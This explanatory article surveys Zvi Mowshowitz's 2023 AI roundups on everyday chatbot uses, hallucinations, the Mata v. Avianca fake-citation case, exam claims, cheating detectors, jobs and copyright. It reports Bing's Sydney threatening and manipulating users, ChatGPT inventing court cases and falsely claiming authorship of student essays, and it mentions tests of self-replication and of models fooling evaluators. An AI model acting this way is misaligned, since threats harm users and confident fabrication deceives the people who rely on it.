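# Everyday AI in Zvi Mowshowitz's 2023 roundups: uses, failures and ordinary harms

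## The weekly roundups and what "mundane" meant in them

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who has published a long weekly post on artificial intelligence since February 2023. Before that, he studied mathematics at Columbia University, entered the hall of fame for the card game Magic: The Gathering, ran a medical research company called MetaMed, and worked at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. His roundups appear on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, and on LessWrong, a forum whose members were arguing about the dangers of advanced AI long before chatbots worked well. The show notes to *Pick Your Poison*, his eleventh appearance on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in 2026, call him "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle". He has also taken part in the field he covers. He mentioned in *AI #144* that he helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives money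 to nonprofits, with its recommendations in 2024 and 2025.

Each numbered post, or roundup, collects the week's news, papers and arguments, largely as links and quotations with Mowshowitz's comments around them. The posts are very long. In *AI #4*, written when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, he estimated that the model could take in at most a third of the first Harry Potter book at once, or half of one roundup. Much of the text is about ordinary life with chatbots, which he called "mundane": what people used them for that week, what the chatbots got wrong, and who feared for a job. Another large share is about the possibility that some later AI will kill everyone. In *AI #2*, he called that outcome "highly probable (although not near certain)" if anyone builds such an AI, and from then on he covered the two subjects in separate parts of each post.

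### Sydney

A product launch that went wrong prompted the series. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using technology from OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT about two and a half months earlier. Users discovered that the chatbot's internal codename was Sydney and that its replies could turn hostile. Mowshowitz turned a browser window full of tabs about the chatbot into *AI #1*.

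Microsoft's chatbot Sydney told a man who had published its hidden rules, "My rules are more important than not harming you." When someone asked where the new Avatar film was showing, it argued that the year was still 2022 and scolded the person for being a bad user. In a long conversation with a New York Times reporter who asked about its "shadow self", it eventually declared its love for the reporter and insisted that the reporter's marriage was unhappy. Microsoft then limited users to five messages per conversation and fifty per day, and stopped the chatbot from discussing itself.

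The search tool runs on a large language model, which has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Given the beginning of a document, the model calculates which words or pieces of words are likely to follow, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In a chatbot, the document is a conversation. Mowshowitz compared the way such models store facts to lossy compression: the model keeps a compressed version of what it has read, with detail missing, and "rehydrates" it on request. The result reads fluently even when the model fills in the missing detail incorrectly.

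On this account, a threat from Sydney is a prediction of what a threatening character would write at that point in the conversation. Mowshowitz accepted in *AI #2* that models do not get angry but certainly predict angry replies. John Wentworth, whom he quoted at length in the first roundup, concluded that a model's sentence about planning to kill you is almost no evidence that any plan exists inside it. He distinguished this from output that actually led to someone's death, or that the model had optimised to do so.

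ChatGPT was also a language model, but it did not behave like this. The best available explanation came from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training pushes it towards the ones they like. Gwern guessed that Microsoft, racing to beat Google to market, had skipped this slow step and given a newer and stronger OpenAI model some quick training on sample dialogues. Bing could also search the live web, so once people had posted Sydney's worst lines, a question about Sydney could bring those lines into the conversation for the model to continue. Mowshowitz thought Gwern's explanation was probably right, though it was an outsider's guess. A week later he had to complicate it, because Microsoft had been trying out a prototype in other markets for about a year, and a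 user had reported similar behaviour the previous November. That makes haste a weaker excuse, since Microsoft had received a warning and, as Mowshowitz read it, had failed to notice.

He did not think the episode had done much damage. As a user, he considered a chatbot's erratic behavior an "acceptable issue" because he could restart the chat. If Bing had somehow begun to hunt people down, Microsoft could still have switched it off. False statements of fact bothered him more. But the precedent Sydney set alarmed him, because a large company had rushed out a system that nobody understood in order to win a race.

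### The ground rules

Mowshowitz opened *AI #1* with nine "points of order". He wanted the post to make sense to people who had never heard of LessWrong or its vocabulary. He planned to keep mostly to the past week and leave out almost everything technical, in part because he was "not so up to speed on that kind of thing". He would not speculate about how anyone might get to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He described himself as an amateur, here as everywhere else, and expected people who knew more to correct him, since writing quickly left little time to collect their notes in advance. He advised readers to skip around.

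These rules affect how far one can trust the early posts. Mowshowitz had not yet been able to try the new Bing when he wrote about it, so he worked from screenshots, transcripts and other people's reports. He knew this material could be unreliable. He remarked of one set of instructions Sydney had supposedly revealed that inventing plausible text to match what the user hopes to find is exactly what language models are good at. He also disclosed that he owned shares in both Microsoft and Google. A roundup is therefore a good record of what well-informed people were sharing in a given week and what one opinionated reader made of it, but a weaker guide to whether a particular screenshot was genuine.

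### Mundane utility

In economics, "utility" means the benefit someone gets from a thing. Mowshowitz used the phrase "mundane utility" without formally defining it, so readers have to infer its meaning from his usage.

Mowshowitz first used the phrase in passing in *AI #1*, where he wrote that Microsoft's rule against Sydney discussing itself was a loss to anyone having fun but "shouldn't interfere with mundane utility". A few pages later, it was the heading for a discussion of whether chat would be a better way to search than a keyword box. Chat remembers the previous question and can consider what you are trying to do, but it is slower to read than a list of results, harder to sell advertising on, and likely to annoy websites that lose visitors to it. In *AI #2* the heading became "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility", and the section gave tips such as having ChatGPT list the costs a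 new business will face, or giving it notes on a draft instead of asking for a new one each time. He came closest to defining the phrase in the contents list of *AI #4*, where he described the section as "Practical applications."

Mundane utility is the ordinary practical value people get from existing AI systems. The word "mundane" excludes AI that takes the future out of human hands. Mundane gains can still be large. In *AI #25*, from August 2023, Mowshowitz discussed the economist Tyler Cowen's estimate that AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to yearly economic growth. Sustained over decades, that would be a great deal of money, perhaps enough to spare a government from raising taxes. Mowshowitz still called it the forecast of a "mundane-AI-only world", because in Cowen's picture intelligence remains one input among many and AI offers nothing different in kind from what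 people offer.

A couple of weeks later, Mowshowitz was applying "mundane" to harms as well as benefits. In *AI #27*, he asked whether good AI can protect people from bad AI, and separated the debate about "mundane systems and risks" from the one about future existential risks, meaning risks to the survival of humanity. A scam or a fake photograph counts as a mundane risk in this sense even if it ruins somebody's life.

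By that summer the heading also had a counterpart, "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility". It covered failures of the technology, but also people using it foolishly or refusing to use it sensibly. The first entry under it in *AI #25* is about asking a chatbot to analyse one's Twitter statistics and not seeing that the results are meaningless. Mowshowitz said this was not the AI's fault. In the autumn of 2026, he wrote in *AI #193* that the main reason people got no use out of AI was still that they were not using it.

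Under mundane utility, the same issue includes a joke by Rob Miles, who makes videos about the dangers of AI. Miles set the chance that AI wipes out humanity against its help in choosing a plastic tub for a mini-fridge, and concluded that nobody could tell whether AI was a bad thing.

### How he divided the posts

The first roundup had no clear division. Its twenty sections moved loosely from specific topics to catastrophic ones, with a discussion of how suddenly AI might outrun human control placed between sections on jobs and productivity statistics. In *AI #2*, Mowshowitz grouped the sections and explained the grouping to readers. Sections 2 to 9 covered shorter-term developments and their practical consequences, sections 10 to 20 covered the more distant future and the chance that AI would destroy everything of value, and the last two covered leftover news and jokes.

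A week later, in *AI #3*, Mowshowitz said the structure was settling. Sections 2 to 17 now covered matters of present interest, and sections 18 to 25 were about "not destroying all value in the universe". He admitted that the boundary was fuzzy and gave the Waluigi effect as his main example. This is the idea, named after the villainous double of a Nintendo hero, that training a chatbot to play a well-behaved character also makes it easier to call up the opposite character. It helped explain a current problem, Sydney's repeated slips into a dark alter ego, and Mowshowitz thought it was also a clue to what might go wrong with far more capable systems. He put it in section 17, the last of the sections on present matters, and included his section on Sydney in that group too.

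The split between safety and other developments was a way of sorting a week's reading, and Mowshowitz departed from it again in *AI #4* because GPT-4 had arrived and he wanted everything about it together. He put four sections on the new model's safety (5 to 8) near the front, straight after the announcement. The rest followed the usual order, with other developments up to section 23, safety and the survival of humanity from 24 to 32, and then jokes.

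Some headings within the near-term part became fixtures. "They Took Our Jobs", which had an exclamation mark the first time, covers work and unemployment. It is a catchphrase from the cartoon *South Park*, and the mockery is deliberate. Mowshowitz began the first such section by listing nine ways in which a job is a benefit and nine in which it is a harm, and he doubted that losing some jobs to machines would be a disaster. "Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon" covers fakes, spam, bots and impostors. It began in *AI #1* as "Botpocalypse Soon?", above a warning that chatbots would bring a flood of scams. Mowshowitz added "Deepfaketown" in *AI #2*, when he discussed a deepfake video of Senator Elizabeth Warren. "Botpocalypse" is also mocking, since in early 2023 he expected society to cope with all of these problems.

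### From "AI safety" to notkilleveryoneism

Mowshowitz needed a name for the other part of the post, but the obvious one, "AI safety", had become ambiguous. He complained in *AI #1* that when people used the term in early 2023, they usually meant making sure that a chatbot did not say anything racist. He thought companies cared so much about this because nothing else was as likely to bring a hostile article or a hearing in Congress, or to get the people in charge fired. He granted that racism and inequality caused by AI were "very real" problems, but objected that people had hijacked a term for a different problem, the extinction of humanity. He offered no count to back up "usually", which reads as an impression formed from watching many people try to trick ChatGPT into using slurs.

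The GPT-4 release gave him a better example of "safety" being used for two different things. OpenAI reported that the new model was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for forbidden content, which Mowshowitz introduced as safety "as in not saying bad words". OpenAI's safety paper on the model also described a test in which the Alignment Research Center, an independent group, checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. A model could do very well on the first measure and still be dangerous on the second.

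His replacement was deliberately blunt, so it was hard to confuse with a policy on rude language. It appeared in *AI #1* as "Don't-Kill-Everyone-ism" and had become "NotKillEveryoneism" by *AI #2*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, also used the word in a post that March about an "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)" problem (MIRI, 2023). Alignment is the usual term for getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, campaigned for the new word too, but didn't persuade many people outside his own circle.

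Mowshowitz soon dropped it from his headings. By August 2023 he was using "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone", which needs no explanation. That heading still appeared in *AI #196*, on 26 November 2026, along with "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility", "They Took Our Jobs" and "Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon". "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility" was missing that week, but he had used it three weeks earlier.

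## What chatbots were good for, what they made up, and schoolwork

Mowshowitz shared many more uses for AI than he adopted. In May 2023, *AI #12* included a reviewer's list of the twenty best AI apps for work. Mowshowitz added that he often used three chatbots (ChatGPT, Bing and Google's Bard) and the image generator Stable Diffusion, and "so far that's been it, really". He found the other tools he had tried more trouble than they were worth, though he hadn't tried most of the list.

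### Looking things up

Mowshowitz mostly asked the chatbots questions. In *AI #13*, he wrote that talking to an AI was more useful, compared with Google, the less he knew about a subject, and also when he wanted a particular fact and had no idea where to find it. A chatbot can work from a clumsy description that lacks the keywords a search would need. Patrick McKenzie, who writes about software and finance, had pointed out that people who are bad at using Google have the most to gain from this, and that few of them take part in debates about AI. Bing's chatbot should have been good at finding news, but it tended to link to Microsoft's own MSN pages instead of other sites, which Mowshowitz found so obnoxious that the tool became much less useful to him.

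GPT-4 was also good at technical support. In April 2023, after someone used it to get the video game Max Payne 3 running, Mowshowitz said it handled such problems much better than human support staff. He admitted it sometimes made things up, but didn't think the humans were reliable either.

Mowshowitz tried writing with Lex, a word processor with a built-in AI assistant, but *AI #2* reports that he "almost never" kept any text it produced. He rated it marginally better than nothing because its suggestions often made him laugh and he sometimes used it to look something up. *AI #3*, a week later, again calls AI useless for the writing itself, though it helped him find information or work out how to do some other task along the way. He didn't expect everyone to have the same experience. The post also discusses an experiment in which ChatGPT made professionals faster and better at routine writing,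 and he remarks that most writing is "the opposite of creative".

*AI #14*, from the start of June, cites a survey in which only 2 percent of adults found ChatGPT "extremely useful", the answer Mowshowitz thought he would probably give himself. He called the numbers strong, but he also asked who had tried it. If the early users were the people with the most to gain, the figure is less informative about everyone else.

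In *AI #15* Mowshowitz admitted that GPT-4 often disappointed him, but he thought he should try it more often, because an attempt took little effort compared with what he got when it worked, and each one made him better at using it. The same post quotes an enthusiast who discussed ingredients with GPT-4 every night and estimated that dinner was now about 30 percent tastier, and a pharmacist who tried hard to get useful work out of ChatGPT and failed. Mowshowitz agreed with the pharmacist about those tasks, because checking the answers would have used up any time they saved.

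Chatbots also helped people who had no expert to ask. *AI #17* describes chatbots in India that helped poor people find their way through the legal system. Other sources of help tended to demand bribes, and users called the chatbot a "bribe-rejecting robot". Mowshowitz speculated that the returns to using language models might be U-shaped, with large benefits for people at the cutting edge who invest the time and for people who lack other resources and can now ask a question in any language. One example of the first group was the mathematician Terence Tao, who was using AI to anticipate questions at talks and to suggest research ideas.

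By July, Mowshowitz was often getting a better answer by working with an AI than either produced alone, as he reported in *AI #21*. The economist Tyler Cowen had found the same. The AI still made a lot of errors, so Mowshowitz thought users had to know how and when to check it, and had to avoid dropping other sources of information too early. This is sensible advice, but it's hardest to follow when you know nothing about a subject, because it's hard to notice that part of the answer is invented. That is also when he found chatbots most useful.

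### Invented facts

Mowshowitz wrote of Bing in *AI #1* that "everything will have to be verified." He cited a test in which someone asked the new chatbot about recent major news stories. The 15 replies were timely and relevant, but 7 contained inaccurate information, typically a wrong detail, often an important one, in otherwise correct material. Some replies cited respectable news sources that did not support the claim. Fifteen replies are too few to establish an error rate, but they showed that Bing's citations needed checking.

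Nicholas Diakopoulos, a researcher on computing and journalism, proposed that Microsoft withdraw the product and hire hundreds of fact-checkers to vet answers to news questions in advance. Bing would then give the vetted answer to everyone who asked about a story. Mowshowitz called this a "non-starter". If a model works like lossy compression, as he thought, it stores no finished sentences for a checker to correct. Fixing one answer does not improve the next, which the model builds from the same incomplete material. He also thought that people underestimate how hard fact-checking is, and that nobody could do it in real time for everything users ask.

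The objection doesn't fully address the proposal. Diakopoulos wanted to replace the model's answer on news topics, which can work regardless of how the model stores facts. The problem is that there are too many topics. A team could vet answers about the week's ten biggest stories, but people would also ask about others. Mowshowitz had more hope for changing how the system attributed claims to its references.

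Bard was worse. In *AI #12*, Mowshowitz describes asking it about an article in the magazine Quillette. Bard named the philosopher Toby Ord as the author. When Mowshowitz asked if it was sure, it produced an apology and named another philosopher, Nick Bostrom. Asking again only got him a second guess, and a New York lawyer would soon have the same problem publicly.

### Mata v. Avianca

The lawyer, Steven Schwartz, represented a man who was suing the airline Avianca. Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, pieced the story together from the court documents. Schwartz's side asked ChatGPT for earlier cases that supported an argument. ChatGPT invented several, and Schwartz's side cited them in a brief. Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find these cases, and the judge ordered Schwartz's side to produce copies. They had ChatGPT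 write out the judicial opinions and filed those too.

Judge P. Kevin Castel looked for the cases himself and consulted clerks at some of the courts that had supposedly decided them. The New Republic reported that he concluded six appeared to be "bogus judicial decisions with bogus quotes and bogus internal citations". Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca also had to answer for the filings, because Schwartz could not file documents himself after Avianca moved the case to federal court. Castel later fined the two men and their firm $5,000.

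At a hearing on 8 June 2023, Schwartz said he had thought ChatGPT was "a super search engine" with greater reach than the standard legal databases, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *I did not comprehend that ChatGPT could fabricate cases* (2023). The mistake is understandable, because ChatGPT answered questions as a search engine does and nothing in its prose showed which parts were made up. But Schwartz was a lawyer with a legal question, and any of those databases would have shown him that the cases did not exist.

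In *AI #14*, Mowshowitz filed the affair under things language models don't do, wrote one line about it ("An attorney seems to have not realized"), and left the rest to other people's posts. The longest was by Courtney Milan, a novelist and former law professor, who could not see how the lawyers had missed the problem after their opponents and then the judge pointed it out. Milan thought the case for disbarment rested on their lying to the court after they were caught, since people will always look for shortcuts and ChatGPT will make up citations. That puts most of the blame on the humans, as Mowshowitz generally did with such failures. When the writer Nassim Taleb went looking for ChatGPT's hallucinations and denounced it for them, Mowshowitz agreed in *AI #15* that the problem was large and real, but added that looking for failures was no way to get any use out of the system.

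### From 20 percent to 2

He thought AI companies could fix much of it. When chatbots are trained on human ratings, raters who don't check a confident invention give it a good mark. Mowshowitz's *AI #2* suggests that companies hire evaluators who check whether answers are true, punish inventions harshly, and give generous partial credit for "I don't know" or "my best guess is X". He expected this to work on systems like ChatGPT and Sydney, but not on a much more capable AI, which would find better ways to fool its evaluators. He had other ideas for reducing hallucinations but chose not to publish them.

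A second remedy would have shown users which answers were likely to be wrong, without removing the errors. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. Graphs in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed that the model's calibration was very good before it was trained on human ratings and much worse afterwards. To Mowshowitz, the calibration errors looked like the ones people make when they sort everything into "highly unlikely", "plausible", "50/50" and "probably". In *AI #4*, he imagined a chatbot that colours each claim according to the model's confidence and gives the exact number on a right-click. To recover the information lost in training, he also proposed that the finished model write candidate answers and the version from before that training estimate how likely each one was to be correct.

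That would have helped with a problem that the physicist Michael Nielsen raised in the same discussion. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 hallucinated much less than its predecessor, but Nielsen noted that you see the most hallucinations where you are not checking for them. A warning colour could show readers which sentences to check, but it would not catch claims that the model got wrong with confidence.

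The forecast came in reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that ChatGPT would have much impact while it made things up. Mowshowitz expected "dramatic and rapid improvement" over the next few years. He thought cutting the hallucination rate from 20 percent to 2 percent was "super doable" and believed he could do it himself with one exceptionally good software engineer. But he didn't expect such systems to become as reliable as a self-driving car has to be, so they would remain unsuitable for applications that can't tolerate any mistakes.

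He didn't say what the 20 percent was a percentage of. A model's error rate depends on the questions. It can be close to zero on capital cities and very high on the birthdays of obscure academics, so nobody can score the forecast exactly as he made it.

Later research from OpenAI supported his diagnosis. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that models keep guessing because the standard tests reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 percent chance of being right gains a fifth of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by answering "I don't know". They proposed taking points off for errors. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75 percent, the point at which the expected gain and loss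 cancel out. Mowshowitz had suggested something similar in March 2023. OpenAI's researchers were still arguing for it two and a half years later, which suggests that the obvious remedy was harder to put into practice than he had supposed, or that companies had too little reason to try.

Error rates for news were far above 2 percent. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, and 20 percent of answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or out-of-date information. The 45 percent isn't directly comparable to Bing's 7 out of 15 (47 percent), because the Bing figure counted answers with inaccurate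 information, while the later one also counted bad sourcing and missing context. News is also hard for a language model, since the facts may have changed since its training. Still, the results are evidence against a general drop to 2 percent by mid-2025, when the broadcasters collected the answers. They don't show how often the much stronger models of late 2026 make things up.

### Exams

In the exam results released with GPT-4, the model did well on Advanced Placement tests, which American high-school students take for college credit, in biology, statistics, economics and chemistry, but struggled with English. Several people took this to mean that English was in a sense the harder subject. Mowshowitz wrote that if a model that passes most tests can't pass one that schools give to teenagers, "a plausible hypothesis is that the test is dumb". As he saw it, the English test checks whether students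 follow the arbitrary conventions of high-school essays, while answers on the other tests are right for reasons anyone could work out.

Michael Vassar, a co-founder of MetaMed, disagreed. He thought the exam rewarded a very particular kind of creativity that GPT-4 lacked, and not outside knowledge, so it had correctly identified a weakness. Mowshowitz expected that someone who explained to GPT-4 what the examiners wanted could get it to a 4 out of 5, while Vassar thought this would not be easy. If a few instructions were enough, GPT-4 would seem to have lacked knowledge of the rules more than creativity. Mowshowitz hadn't run the experiment and had never taken the exam, and he was unsure how different the two explanations were.

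OpenAI had put GPT-4 at the 90th percentile on the bar exam, but *AI #14* reports a re-evaluation that put it between the 63rd and 68th. The original comparison group included many people retaking the exam after failing it. Among those who passed, GPT-4 was at the 48th percentile, which made it, in Mowshowitz's words, "an average lawyer".

Then a paper claimed that GPT-4 could get a perfect score on questions from the courses required for mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *AI #17*, the researchers gave GPT-4 the correct solutions and had it grade its own answers. When an answer fell short, they tried different prompts until it got full marks. Some prompts contained worked examples almost identical to the question, and about 4 percent of the test questions lacked information needed to solve them. When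 critics reran part of the test without the examples or retries, GPT-4 got about 58 percent of the first 96 questions they graded right. Mowshowitz said he would have considered a claim of 95 percent a stretch worth checking, but that 100 percent was a clear sign something was wrong. Because he published only once a week, he had seen the rebuttals first.

### Cheating and detectors

An instructor in Texas made a similar mistake when grading final papers. He asked ChatGPT whether it had written them, and it said that it had. *AI #12* says that he marked down every student, but Slashdot's *Professor Failed More Than Half His Class*, which summarises the same Rolling Stone report, says more than half. Some of them had already taken part in the graduation ceremony, and the university temporarily withheld their diplomas. Mowshowitz commented that this "is not how any of this works". ChatGPT had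 no record of what it had written for other people, so its reply was plausible but was not evidence that the students had used it.

Software built to detect AI text wasn't much better. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because of low accuracy, according to SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT detectors still have trouble separating human and AI-generated texts* (2023). *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, by the security expert Schneier (2023), quotes OpenAI's advice to teachers, which says that a detector the company had tried to train labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. There were signs that such tools might disproportionately affect students who were still learning English or whose writing was formulaic. Cheats could evade detectors by making small edits, and Schneier did not expect the detectors to win this arms race.

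Mowshowitz was more willing than most teachers to give up the assignments. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, had listed systems that would break because they treat time spent on a document as a sign of quality, among them college application essays, grant proposals and letters of recommendation. In *AI #12* Mowshowitz answered that such systems "largely deserve to break". He argued that when everybody must spend weeks on an essay and only some applicants get a place, all that time is wasted except for what the winners' effort signals about them. He wanted a limit on how much time and effort such signals take. His argument is stronger against application essays, which exist to sort people, than against homework, where the time a student spends may be the point.

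The economist Bryan Caplan holds that higher education mostly certifies students as able and willing to conform, and teaches them little that they will use. He therefore predicted that AI would make cheating easier but otherwise leave colleges much as they were. Mowshowitz replied in *AI #14* that he accepted only part of the theory. He argued that colleges need a plausible story that students are learning something, and some students who really came to learn. He also expected AI to change the job market, and education with it, far more than Caplan did. Chatbots could suit both students who want to learn and students who don't. Now that chatbots could take in a whole book, Mowshowitz asked whether people would use them to understand it better or to avoid reading it.

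The same issue describes how a teacher, C. W. Howell, used ChatGPT's faults in a lesson. Howell had a class generate essays from a set prompt and then criticise them, and all 63 essays contained hallucinations. The exercise worked as a lesson, but Mowshowitz wanted to see the prompt, since 63 essays from one prompt are a narrower test than 63 from different prompts.

In May 2023, New York City's public schools dropped their ban on ChatGPT. *AI #13* quotes a post calling this "absolutely the right move" because young people need to prepare for the world that is coming. Mowshowitz added no argument of his own and moved on to Apple, which was restricting its employees' access for fear of leaks.

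A part-time instructor of college Earth science wrote in Ars Technica's *To teach in the time of ChatGPT is to know pain* (2026) that generative AI had made the job "mostly miserable", at least in some settings. The instructor teaches online through recorded videos and never sees the students at work.

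## Jobs and copyright

Mowshowitz expected AI to take a lot of jobs, and in early 2023 he was fairly cheerful about it. His argument in *AI #1* starts from the two lists mentioned earlier, of the benefits and drawbacks of jobs. A job gives someone an income and something useful to do. It also uses up part of that person's life and makes the product more expensive, and some jobs consist of competing with other people for a fixed prize.

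If a machine can do the work, most of the costs disappear, but the worker has lost a job and the machine's version may be worse. Mowshowitz was not very worried about quality. He expected rich and poor people to use much the same AI, just as they drink the same Coca-Cola, so people who can't pay a lawyer $600 an hour had the most to gain. But he allowed that a cheap and inferior service could become the default, with nobody offering the old one at the old price.

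### Jobs in waiting

Mowshowitz argued that when people learned to produce more with less labour in the past, some jobs disappeared and others replaced them. If that didn't happen this time, labour would get cheaper, but the cost of living would also fall, and society as a whole would have more to spend. Childcare and string quartets are expensive now because of what economists call cost disease. A quartet needs as many hours of musicians' time as ever, while rising productivity elsewhere has pushed up everyone's wages. With more people looking for work, this would partly reverse. Unemployment was also close to its minimum, which suggested to him that people wanted a great deal of work done but couldn't afford to hire anyone for it. In *AI #3*, he called these unfilled positions "jobs in waiting" and expected displaced workers to fill them.

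His best example was software. Every place he had worked that employed software engineers had more for them to build than they could manage. Suppose a feature would take an engineer ten weeks to build but is worth only eight weeks of the engineer's pay to the firm. The firm leaves it unbuilt. If AI makes the engineer 50 percent faster, the feature takes less than seven weeks and is worth building. The firm then needs more hours of engineering in total only if enough such features are waiting to increase the amount of software it wants by more than half. Mowshowitz didn't predict whether demand for programmers in general would rise or fall, assuming the faster code wasn't full of hidden bugs. But he thought a 50 percent speed-up would probably lead him to spend more time coding himself.

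This argument is about whether there will be work, and much less about what it will pay. One of its steps is that labour gets cheaper, so a translator who ends up minding children for less money still counts as a success. Cheaper goods are supposed to make up for the lower pay. But in the same post Mowshowitz noted that his family mostly consumed things like food, housing and healthcare, and he found it plausible but "not so obvious" that AI would make much difference to those.

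### Andreessen and Caplan

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen shared this optimism, with a simpler argument that AI cannot raise overall unemployment because it is already illegal in most heavily regulated sectors. He expected these sectors, which include healthcare and education, to eventually make up nearly the whole economy, because their prices keep rising while prices in lightly regulated sectors fall.

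Mowshowitz agreed that regulation would slow things down, and had listed this as a second reason for calm in his first roundup. But he thought Andreessen's argument went too far, since it works only if no improvement can ever reach the regulated sectors. If a country insists on spending 18 percent of its income on healthcare and the sector becomes twice as efficient, patients get twice as much care for the same money. Andreessen had also told critics to choose between complaining about lost jobs in the cheap sectors and complaining about high prices in the expensive ones. Mowshowitz replied that hospitals and colleges are expensive for many reasons besides how many people they employ, so prices could fall without layoffs.

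Mowshowitz had less patience with Bryan Caplan, who told a podcast host that he would be surprised if AI took even 9 percent of jobs within 20 years, when the host had asked about 90 percent. Mowshowitz replied in *AI #13* that he too expected new jobs to replace the lost ones, but that Caplan was predicting AI would hardly displace anyone in the first place. Caplan was also losing a bet at the time about whether AI could pass his exams. The best defence of his number is that past technologies spread slowly. Mowshowitz wrote that he was still "so confused" after considering that explanation.

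### An experiment with 444 professionals

Early evidence of how ChatGPT affected office work came from an experiment by the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, which Mowshowitz discussed in *AI #3*. They gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks suited to their occupations, with incentives to do them well, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Time taken fell by 0.8 standard deviations. If the times followed a bell curve, a typical person with ChatGPT would have been faster than about 79 percent of those without it. Quality rose by 0.4 standard deviations, and weaker writers gained most. Before they had ChatGPT, people spent about half their time on a rough draft. Afterwards, that share fell by more than half, while the share spent editing more than doubled.

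Two weeks later, only 33 percent of the treated group were using ChatGPT in their jobs. Mowshowitz asked why more of them weren't using it if it was so good. The participants also rated it much less useful for real work than for the experiment, which Noy attributed to ChatGPT's lack of detailed knowledge needed for their jobs. Mowshowitz suspected that the tasks called for generic answers and generic judges rewarded them, "whereas a lot of the actual job is not giving completely generic answers". His explanation seems right, although two weeks in early 2023 was not long for people to change how they worked. He also thought some of them might worry about getting caught.

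Mowshowitz was puzzled that writing skill still mattered about half as much as before, even though many people had just pasted in the question and copied out the answer. He guessed that good writers were better at editing or at knowing what to ask for.

A later trial suggests that AI doesn't always help the weakest most. Researchers gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser for five months. *AI #44* (December 2023) reports that the adviser made no difference on average, but businesses already doing well gained just over 20 percent and struggling ones did about 10 percent worse. Mowshowitz's explanation was that AI drafting helps bad writers most, but AI advice helps only people who can recognise when it is bad.

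### The actors' strike

In July 2023 the screen actors joined Hollywood's writers on strike. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #21* that he had never seen such a clear case for a strike. According to the union, the studios had proposed to scan background actors, pay them for one day, and use their likenesses forever. Mowshowitz would have accepted studios using AI to make reasonable changes to scenes an actor had filmed, within the same project. He said he didn't know enough about streaming profits to take a position on them.

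He objected to the price and the lack of consent, which fits with his optimism about jobs. He was gloomier about voice actors. When their union agreed terms in January 2024 for licensing voices to an AI company for use in games, he wrote in *AI #46* that what mattered was the minimum pay. He expected a race to the bottom once studios got used to synthetic voices, and didn't see how any contract could protect the actors for long.

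### When AI can do the next job too

The argument from jobs in waiting holds only if people are the best or cheapest way to do the waiting work. An AI that can replace a programmer may also be able to do whatever the programmer would have done next. Mowshowitz didn't spell this out in his first roundup. On whether this time would be different, he wrote, "Many say so. Many always say so."

In *AI #21*, Mowshowitz discussed early figures suggesting that employment had grown in the jobs most exposed to AI. He thought small gains in productivity were very likely to have that effect, but warned that this was little evidence about effects orders of magnitude larger. He was more explicit in *AI #46*, where he asked what happens when the range of jobs left for people narrows faster than new ones open up. He thought this would probably happen and wrote, "We don't have a good answer."

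Duolingo, the language-learning company, dropped many of its contract translators and kept others to check the AI's work. In response, Mowshowitz said he expected the price of poor translation to fall almost to zero and the price of good translation to fall much less. He thought the best translators would be all right for a while, and he advised average ones to find another line of work.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

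*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, is the best-known study of young workers. It used American payroll records and found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to people their age in less exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the exposed occupations had held steady or grown. If firms do have a lot of work waiting to be done, they apparently aren't hiring beginners to do it. However, the study doesn't show whether young people who would have worked in these occupations found other jobs, and technology firms were cutting back for other reasons in the same period.

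### "Expect fights. Expect legislation."

Much like the actors, authors and newspapers objected that companies were using their work without asking. Mowshowitz had predicted a version of this complaint in *AI #1*, expecting people to regard chat search, which reduces visits to websites, as stealing the sites' content. He also expected fights and legislation, and thought the complaint much more reasonable than the demand that Google and Facebook pay for linking to news.

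In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and the writers Christopher Golden and Richard Kadrey sued OpenAI and Meta. Semafor reported their claim that the companies had trained models on books from "shadow libraries", collections of pirated copies. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September, with George R. R. Martin among the plaintiffs. By then OpenAI faced four suits from authors in three months, according to Tubefilter's *'Game of Thrones' author headlines copyright infringement suit against ChatGPT developer OpenAI* (2023). When nonfiction authors brought another, Mowshowitz wrote "let's have it out" in *AI #46*, since hardly anyone disputed the facts.

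The New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed on 27 December 2023, came closer to his forecast. According to JD Supra, it concerned ChatGPT and Copilot, the new name for the Bing chatbot Mowshowitz had been writing about in February. The newspaper complained, among other things, that the chatbots reproduced its articles without prominent links, which gave readers less reason to visit its site. In January 2024 Mowshowitz observed that American lawmakers seemed to agree that OpenAI should pay for its data but had so far done nothing about it.

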